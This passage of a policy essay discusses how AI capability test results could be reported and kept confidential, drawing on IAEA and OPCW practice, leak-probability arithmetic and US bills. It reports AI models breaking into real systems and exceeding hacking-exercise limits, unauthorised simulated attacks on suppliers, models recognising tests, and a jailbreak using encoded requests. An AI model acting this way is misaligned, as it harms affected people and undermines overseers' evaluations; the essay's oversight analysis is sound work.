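Preparing to share evidence can also help the company find incidents it missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found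 no other incidents as serious.

METR has less independence in some of its other work. METR (2026) disclosed in September that it had drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic's release document, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR received no payment for the evaluation.

### What the UK institute publishes

AISI often publishes results for named models. On 1 December 2026 it released *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, about two OpenAI models. The test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its builders had followed a security review and had not planted a way in, so a model had to find one itself.

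Both Astra models broke through in every run they completed. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

AISI also published reasons not to read too much into this. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not get the same help. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error initially gave the models more access than AISI had intended. These caveats make the report much more useful than a bare score, because readers can see that it measures what the models can do, not what a criminal could do with the public version on a well-defended network.

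Readers can also compare an outside result like this with the developer's own rating. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI had said it could not rule this out for its then upcoming Astra model. AISI judged that its results supported the Critical rating for both models.

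In that case AISI and the developer agreed. AISI has also published findings unfavourable to developers. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so the incident also reflected badly on its own precautions. In October AISI and Anthropic published further investigations on the same day, as described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Readers could compare two accounts of the same events, which METR's readers usually can't do. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

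AISI publishes detailed figures for some tests. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts on an easier simulated network with 32 steps, completing 22 steps on average. But for tests it ran internally in 2025, AISI later gave only the summary finding that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones. People outside AISI can't tell how many other results it holds or whether those are more alarming.

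AISI could publish more than METR partly because success rates on a simulated network reveal little about how OpenAI trains its models, whereas METR's best evidence was about how Anthropic does its research. Defenders also needed the cyber results. After the December report, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, and they could hardly have acted on a secret finding. The case for publishing would be weaker for a biology test, where a detailed account of success might teach someone how to make a weapon.

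### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a treaty body comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could add other powerful states, and a technical body would check compliance.

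The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Governments would also have to find nearly all advanced AI chips and bring them under supervision. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips.

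The technical body would have an Information Consolidation division, which would receive intelligence from member states and reports from whistleblowers. It would have to keep confidential channels for informants and protect commercial, industrial and state secrets, a duty worded much like the one in the IAEA's model agreement. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could still leak sensitive information. They accept this risk, along with the loss of America's lead in AI, because they think racing to build superintelligence is more dangerous.

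This draft is only a partial model for capability reports. The body would mostly learn where chips are, who is training what and whether anyone is doing banned research. It would need less information about how well a finished model can hack a company or design a virus, because the agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building such models. If the limits worked, the most sensitive capability reports might never exist, but the council would quickly need to know what a system could do if someone had secretly broken the limits to build it.

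Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive approach in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify whether each country regulates AI properly, rather than inspecting companies. It could presumably do much of this work without seeing raw test results, but it would then depend on national regulators to be honest about them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. In autumn 2026, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, even though a summit with Xi Jinping had made some progress, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

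### Bills before the US Congress

Three major proposals in Congress would give the federal government more information about frontier AI, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how close officials would get to the evidence:

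- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on evaluations but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the regulator would need enough evidence to decide beforehand.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

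Secrecy matters most under the SAFE AI Act, because evaluators working inside a company would see unreleased models, research plans and security weaknesses along with the test results. All three proposals would concentrate this information in one department of one government.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in confidence until Politico published it in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described it as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was clearly better than no bill, because it would override so much state law. The override could affect California's reporting system, which Anthropic had helped bring about. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in reply to a critic that the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Anthropic later said it would rewrite its draft's clause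 on state law. The three proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, so California's emergency office could keep receiving its summaries whichever passed.

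## What would the IAEA's design do, and fail to do, with reports on AI capabilities?

People who want an international system for reporting AI test results often point to the IAEA. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a summit in February 2026 that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in July he proposed a US-led forum that would provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks". The forum would also share AI technology with countries and companies that follow its rules, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers nuclear energy in return for inspections.

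Other AI executives would start with American institutions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared Altman's plan with those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants a federal agency that can block a model's release, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who wants an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. Neither institution would by itself tell other governments anything.

The IAEA's history partly supports Altman's side. The agency began in 1957, while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals, so rivals can support a shared inspectorate without trusting each other. It has also given governments a common set of facts. Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (2025), observed that people generally agreed on the facts about Iran even when they disagreed about what to do. But he warned that an IAEA for AI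 would not tell governments how to deal with a country that breaks the rules, and that the rules might cover only the worst risks.

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and concluded that an AI treaty would probably need a hybrid of existing inspection systems. A hybrid seems right for reporting too, because some parts of the IAEA's design suit AI much better than others.

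### What can testers measure?

Two competent teams testing the same AI model may get different results, whereas they should get nearly the same answer if they weigh the same drum of uranium and measure its enrichment. A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, because the testers prompted it badly, or because the developer gave it standing instructions to refuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends giving outside testers more information about a model's set-up, partly so that they can tell inability from refusal.

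A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites research in which models detected tests with up to 80% accuracy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a simpler case, in which researchers discovered only after a model's release that it gave bomb-making instructions when someone disguised the request in a simple code. The paper concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

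Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while AI testers can show that a capability is present but can't prove that it is absent. Rost considers this the main obstacle to copying the IAEA, and adds that an AI tester, unlike a nuclear inspector, must be as capable as the thing under inspection.

The first point is right, but it slightly overstates the contrast with the IAEA. The agency can't prove that something is absent either, since its broader conclusion depends on finding no sign of undeclared material. So its search for undeclared plants, the part of its work that failed in Iraq, has a close equivalent for AI capabilities, but its audits of declared material do not.

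The second point applies mainly to negative findings. A tester can see that a model has broken into a simulated network without being a better hacker than the model. But when a model fails, the tester needs great skill, or help from other AI systems, to be confident that it would also fail for a more determined user.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) avoids much of this problem by focusing on computer chips. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could count and monitor. Baker found that the strongest verification systems for nuclear non-proliferation, arms limits and test bans had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. Nearly all governments also disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even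 told each other where they kept nuclear weapons.

Baker's optimism depends on preparations, including methods of checking chips without exposing the data and software on them. Baker also recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it, as states did when they extended inspections from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities. The argument is persuasive for rules about chips but harder to apply to capability reports, because counting chips shows how large a training run could be but not what the finished model can do.

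Still, a capability report can include some facts that a second team could check, even if that team disagreed about what the results meant. Testers can state exactly which version of a model they tested, how many attempts it made, how much computing power it used and whether its safeguards were on.

### How quickly do the findings age?

News agencies were still quoting the IAEA's June 2025 estimate of Iran's enriched uranium a year later, and the uranium was still as useful for a bomb.

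AI findings go out of date much faster. A reassuring result may stop being true when someone finds a better way to use the same model, or when the developer releases a new one. An alarming result that a government learns in confidence may stop being worth hiding once anyone can download a model with the same capability. If freely downloadable models are 6 to 10 months behind the best ones, as AISI estimated for 2025, that may happen within a year.

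An annual report like the SIR would therefore be a poor precedent, and even quarterly reports could arrive after a model's release. The IAEA's short notices between Board meetings are a better one. A new capability report could go out whenever a developer finishes a much stronger model, starts using it widely inside the company or discovers that an earlier test missed something. Each report should have an expiry date, after which readers shouldn't rely on it as evidence that a system is safe.

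### A company is not a state

A country under safeguards can usually read the IAEA's report on itself, speak when the Board discusses it and sometimes vote. An AI company would have none of these rights unless the rules granted them. A company also has a home government, which can force it to hand over evidence or protect it from foreign inspectors.

Baker points out that nuclear verification has also long had to cover both governments and companies and protect the secrets of both. But a leak could harm an AI company in ways that would hardly trouble a state, by driving away customers or inviting lawsuits. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that fear of liability is one reason companies disclose little about risk. Companies scored 32% on the index's risk section, and 4 of 13 both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release.

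*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where participants suggested "safe harbours", which would protect companies from some legal consequences of reporting a risk. This could help if the protection covers the act of reporting but not the negligence that a report reveals, because otherwise a company could gain immunity for its negligence by reporting it.

Competition is a bigger difference. Other countries can't learn how to enrich uranium from a leaked figure for Iran's uranium, but every rival company could learn where to spend its money from a leaked finding that a particular training method produced a large jump in ability. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting much of METR's November assessment. A government might also spend heavily on its own AI programme because it had read that a foreign model could break into military networks.

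### What would a leak reveal?

A capability report can contain four pieces of information that would do different amounts of harm. Ranked from most to least dangerous, they are:

| What leaks | Who could misuse it | How long the danger lasts |
|---|---|---|
| How testers drew the capability out | Anyone with a similar model, including a downloaded one | Possibly years |
| Which safeguards failed, and how | Anyone with access to that system | Until the developer fixes the weakness, or longer if other systems share it |
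| Which system has the capability | Thieves, rival companies and foreign governments | Until other systems catch up |
| That the capability exists | Rivals deciding what to build | Usually months |

A method for drawing out a dangerous ability comes first because it may work on many models, and nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. *The Singapore Consensus* also lists such methods as possibly too sensitive to share, although it describes some other testing research as a common interest of rivals.

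A failed safeguard can be more urgent. If millions of people use the system, anyone who learns of the weakness could exploit it that day. A failed safeguard ranks lower because the developer can usually fix it, and the information then loses most of its value to an attacker.

Naming the system tells thieves which company to steal from and spies whom to recruit. The harm is small for a public model, since people can already try it themselves, but more serious for a powerful model that a company has kept secret.

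The fact that a capability exists is usually the least harmful thing to reveal about it, because companies advertise what their models can do. The exception is a surprising result from an unreleased model, which shows rivals that something works before they have spent anything on it. But the existence of a capability is also what the public most needs to know about. Hospitals and power companies can't prepare for automated attacks if nobody tells them that AI systems can carry them out.

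These rankings depend on the subject. In biology, even a general account of how a model helped could be dangerous. Combining facts can also make a report more dangerous. A system's name or a vague description of a failed safeguard may be harmless alone, but together they could direct an attacker to the weakness.

### How many readers can keep a secret?

The calculation that gave an 84% chance of a leak from 181 governments also works for individual readers. If each of *n* people independently leaks a report with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is:

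1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1%, so that each reader keeps the secret 999 times out of 1,000, the results are:

| Readers | Chance that one report leaks | Chance of at least one leak from four reports |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 18% |
| 350 | 30% | 75% |
| 1,800 | 83% | More than 99% |

Two readers from each IAEA member state would make roughly 350 readers, and ten from each would make roughly 1,800. The 0.1% is invented. Nobody knows the true figure for diplomats, let alone for readers of capability reports, so the table shows only how quickly the risk grows with the number of readers.

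It also shows that even a small group of readers will probably leak a report eventually. With 50 readers and 20 reports, the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

The assumption of independence is wrong in several ways that matter. All the readers may use the same website, so one stolen password could expose a report even if every reader is honest. If *q* is the chance of such a theft, the formula becomes:

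1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *q* at 5%, the risk is about 10% with 50 readers and 6% with 10, and no further cut in readers can bring it below 5%. At that point, better computer security would help more than a shorter list of readers.

Readers are also more tempted to leak some reports than others. Suppose there are ten reports with 50 readers each. Nobody would bother to leak nine of them, but the tenth is alarming, and each reader has a 1% chance of leaking it. The average chance per reader and report is still 0.1%, and the average risk per report is about 4%, slightly less than in the table. But the alarming report has a 40% chance of leaking, and it is probably the one that people most wanted to protect.

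Finally, a reader in a small group may be more careful because investigators would have few suspects, whereas a leaker among 1,800 readers can expect not to be caught. If so, *p* rises with *n*, and the table understates the advantage of a small group.

### A small file and a report that can survive a leak

An AI body could borrow the IAEA's layers of reporting but sort information by the harm a leak would do. The inner file would contain the methods used to draw out dangerous abilities and the details of failed safeguards. The middle report, for governments, would describe the capability, the system, the test conditions and the remaining doubts. Most of this report would later become public.

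Participants in the workshop on AI risk favoured a similar arrangement, in which many readers would get general findings and only trusted technical bodies would get the details. They thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere. For example, a government may need to know which stage of an attack an AI system makes easier, but not the instructions that testers gave the system.

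Iran apparently obtained internal IAEA documents, so small circulation may not keep the inner file secret. Inspectors can reduce this risk by not taking copies. The chemical weapons treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows sensitive photographs and plans to stay "under lock and key" at the inspected plant, and the IAEA's model agreement has a similar rule for design information.

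For AI, the most sensitive transcripts could likewise stay on the developer's premises, but the developer could then alter or delete evidence against itself. Testers could detect alterations by keeping a digital fingerprint of each transcript, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text. This would work much like a seal on a uranium drum, but it wouldn't stop the developer from destroying the transcript.

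The people who write the middle report should assume that it will leak, as the Secretariat seems to do with its Iran reports. They should therefore explain any result that someone could quote misleadingly. In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read aloud from a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England. He announced that the laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ. The chemical weapons inspectorate explained a few days later that the BZ came from a control sample used to check the laboratory's work, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026). One sentence explaining this beside the result might have made it much harder for Lavrov to make his claim.

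### Fixed wording, with the evidence beside it

The IAEA states its conclusions in standard sentences, which are easy to compare but also easy to misread, as Iran's use of the conclusion about 31 states showed.

AI testers could avoid this with three standard findings that each require different evidence:

| Finding | What the testers must state |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated | How often the system succeeded, what help it had and whether its safeguards were on |
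| Not found | How long skilled testers tried, what access and budget they had, and whether the system might have been holding back |
| Not assessed | Why they could not do the test |

No finding would be called "safe", so a developer couldn't present a two-day test as equal to a two-month one. Testers would still have to judge whether two months were enough. But readers could see when testers had accepted much weaker evidence for one company than for another. Outsiders can't see this when they compare the IAEA's conclusions for Ukraine and Iran.

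A middle report should also name any developer that refuses access, ends a test early or withholds evidence that the testers consider important. The public version could name the developer too, after it has had a chance to explain. The IAEA's annual report for 2019 didn't tell even governments which states had restricted access. In Britain, according to Rost, nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses to let AISI test a model before release.

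Naming companies carries a risk where testing is voluntary, because a company that dislikes the publicity can stop taking part. A rule that lists companies that don't take part as "not assessed" would weaken the incentive to leave, since that entry would also be unfavourable.

### When to publish, and who may answer

The Board usually publishes the Iran reports five to eight days after governments receive them. This works well, but it depends on a vote each time. An AI body could reverse the default by making a middle report public after, say, 30 days unless members voted to withhold particular passages. Members would then have to publish the number of passages withheld, the general reason and a new release date.

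The delay would mainly give the developer time to fix its safeguards. Thirty days might be too short for a difficult fix and too long if criminals are already using the weakness, so the body would need the power to change the date. When a finding involves no such weakness, there is little reason to wait even thirty days.

The developer should see a draft and have perhaps a week to correct mistakes. Its reply would go out on the same day as the report, at the same level of secrecy. In June 2025, readers officially got Iran's rebuttal before the report it answered, and releasing the two together would prevent that.

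The developer should not be able to edit the findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses letting a developer remove security details, trade secrets, legally privileged material and other people's confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. It also describes an exit clause that lets a developer block publication of the findings but not hide the assessment's existence, purpose or dates. This clause is a poor substitute for publication, but it is better than Anthropic's veto over METR's review of its August report, which could have kept the review's existence secret.

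### What should happen after a breach?

The best existing model for a breach procedure comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and weapons stocks under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Unlike the IAEA's safeguards agreements, the convention clearly obliges member states to protect the confidential information they receive. On request, a state must explain how it has handled the information and name the people who received it.

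The confidentiality policy of the OPCW (2017) has three levels of classification:

| Level | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some prejudice to the treaty, a state or a company | General reports on verification |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished facts about production |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Sample results, plant plans, customer lists |

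A document's classification determines how people must protect it, while a separate need-to-know test determines who may read it, so even a senior official has no automatic right to see everything. However, all member states are entitled to the information they need to be sure that others are complying. Keeping classification separate from access is sensible for AI, where a minister may need the conclusion but has no use for the transcript of a successful attack.

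The OPCW's confidentiality policy lets a state choose the classification of any information it supplies, and the OPCW may not lower it without the state's written consent. This part of the policy would work badly for AI, because a company could mark everything it supplied at the highest level. The OPCW's rules forbid a state from using confidentiality to conceal a violation, but an AI body would do better to let testers classify their own findings and give the company a right of appeal.

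The OPCW's Director-General must open an investigation if there is enough evidence that someone has broken the rules, or if a state alleges a breach. Investigators may interview staff, examine records and ask governments how they handled the documents. The Director-General then writes a full report for the people and states directly involved, and a version without the confidential details for any other member state that asks. If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should give a progress report.

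The penalties are much clearer for individuals than for governments. Current staff face discipline, and former staff may receive a written censure, lose financial benefits or be barred from working at the OPCW again. In a serious case, the Director-General can lift a person's immunity so that they can be prosecuted in a national court. If a government leaked the information, it must help resolve the matter and take appropriate legal action. The Director-General may also take the case to the OPCW's Executive Council, but no penalty follows automatically.

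A Confidentiality Commission handles disputes between the OPCW and a state over a breach. Its 20 members, four from each of five regions, serve as individuals and may not hold any other office in the organisation. The commission first tries mediation. If that fails, it writes a report with recommendations that neither side has to accept. Two states in a dispute can agree in advance to let it make a binding decision.

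The commission gets independent administrative support from the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, described how the commission's members would practise on a mock dispute, but mentioned no real one. If there has been none in more than 25 years, the rules may be deterring breaches, or states may not think the commission is worth using.

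#### The Douma leak

A chemical attack that killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018 tested the investigation procedure. The OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. In May 2019 a website published an inspector's unofficial assessment, which suggested that two gas cylinders at the site had been placed there by hand rather than dropped from the air.

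Investigators interviewed 29 people and examined emails and a USB stick. After about seven months, they concluded that two former inspectors, who had both refused to cooperate, had deliberately broken the confidentiality rules. But they did not have enough evidence to show that either had given the document to the website, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020).

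The International Labour Organization's tribunal later ruled that the OPCW had denied one of them due process, and awarded him €20,000. Al-Bab writes that the tribunal did not judge his claims about Douma, but supporters still called him vindicated.

An AI body should expect that even a good procedure may establish that people mishandled secrets without identifying the leaker, even when there are few suspects. Finding the leaker would be much harder if the report had 1,800 authorized readers. The procedure also has to be fair to the accused, because any mistake will make it easier to dismiss both the investigation and the original findings.

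The OPCW's rules would still serve an AI body better than the IAEA's. They wouldn't stop a determined government from leaking, as Lavrov showed, but they would give the body's head the right to ask that government who had read the report.

### Won't these reports become bland?

Officials who expect a report to leak may remove anything from it that could embarrass a government or a company. The IAEA's annual report seems to support this worry, because the Secretariat gradually dropped the inspection scores that Heinonen had found useful.

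But the Iran reports leak more often than the annual report and have stayed detailed. The comparison isn't a fair test, because the Board specifically asks for details on Iran and has never shown as much interest in inspection scores. Still, it suggests that readers' demands may affect the level of detail more than the fear of leaks does.

An AI body could therefore require testers to report certain facts, including the number of attempts and successes, the cost, the state of the safeguards and any refusal of access, and to explain any omission. Testers could still write cautiously about the numbers and save their frankest opinions for a private briefing, but they couldn't quietly stop reporting a failure rate.

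### Why not publish everything?

Full publication would be simpler. A public document can't be leaked, and outside experts could check the work. Secrecy also makes it harder to check claims about a report's contents. The OPCW released only 34 pages of interim findings on Douma from a draft of more than 100. Before the draft leaked, one of the former inspectors reportedly claimed that it described the deaths as unrelated to chemicals. The draft listed this as one possibility and had not ruled out a chemical attack.

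Publishing the results is right for many AI tests, including AISI's cyber tests. But publishing a working method for getting a model's help with a biological weapon would be reckless, and publishing a safeguard failure before it is fixed would help attackers exploit it. In both cases, the harm would outweigh any benefit from public scrutiny.

Companies would also have good reason to withhold their best evidence from testers who had to publish all of it. A law could force companies to hand over specified records, but it would be harder to force engineers to explain which test results worry them. Testers might also avoid writing down a dangerous method, and a later team could not then repeat the test.

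The case against full publication is strong for the inner file but weak for almost everything else. Once the developer has fixed a failed safeguard, few reasons remain to keep the middle report from the public, unless the finding would reveal an unreleased model's training method or help someone make a weapon. A body that wants to keep a whole report secret for longer should have to say which of those dangers it has in mind.
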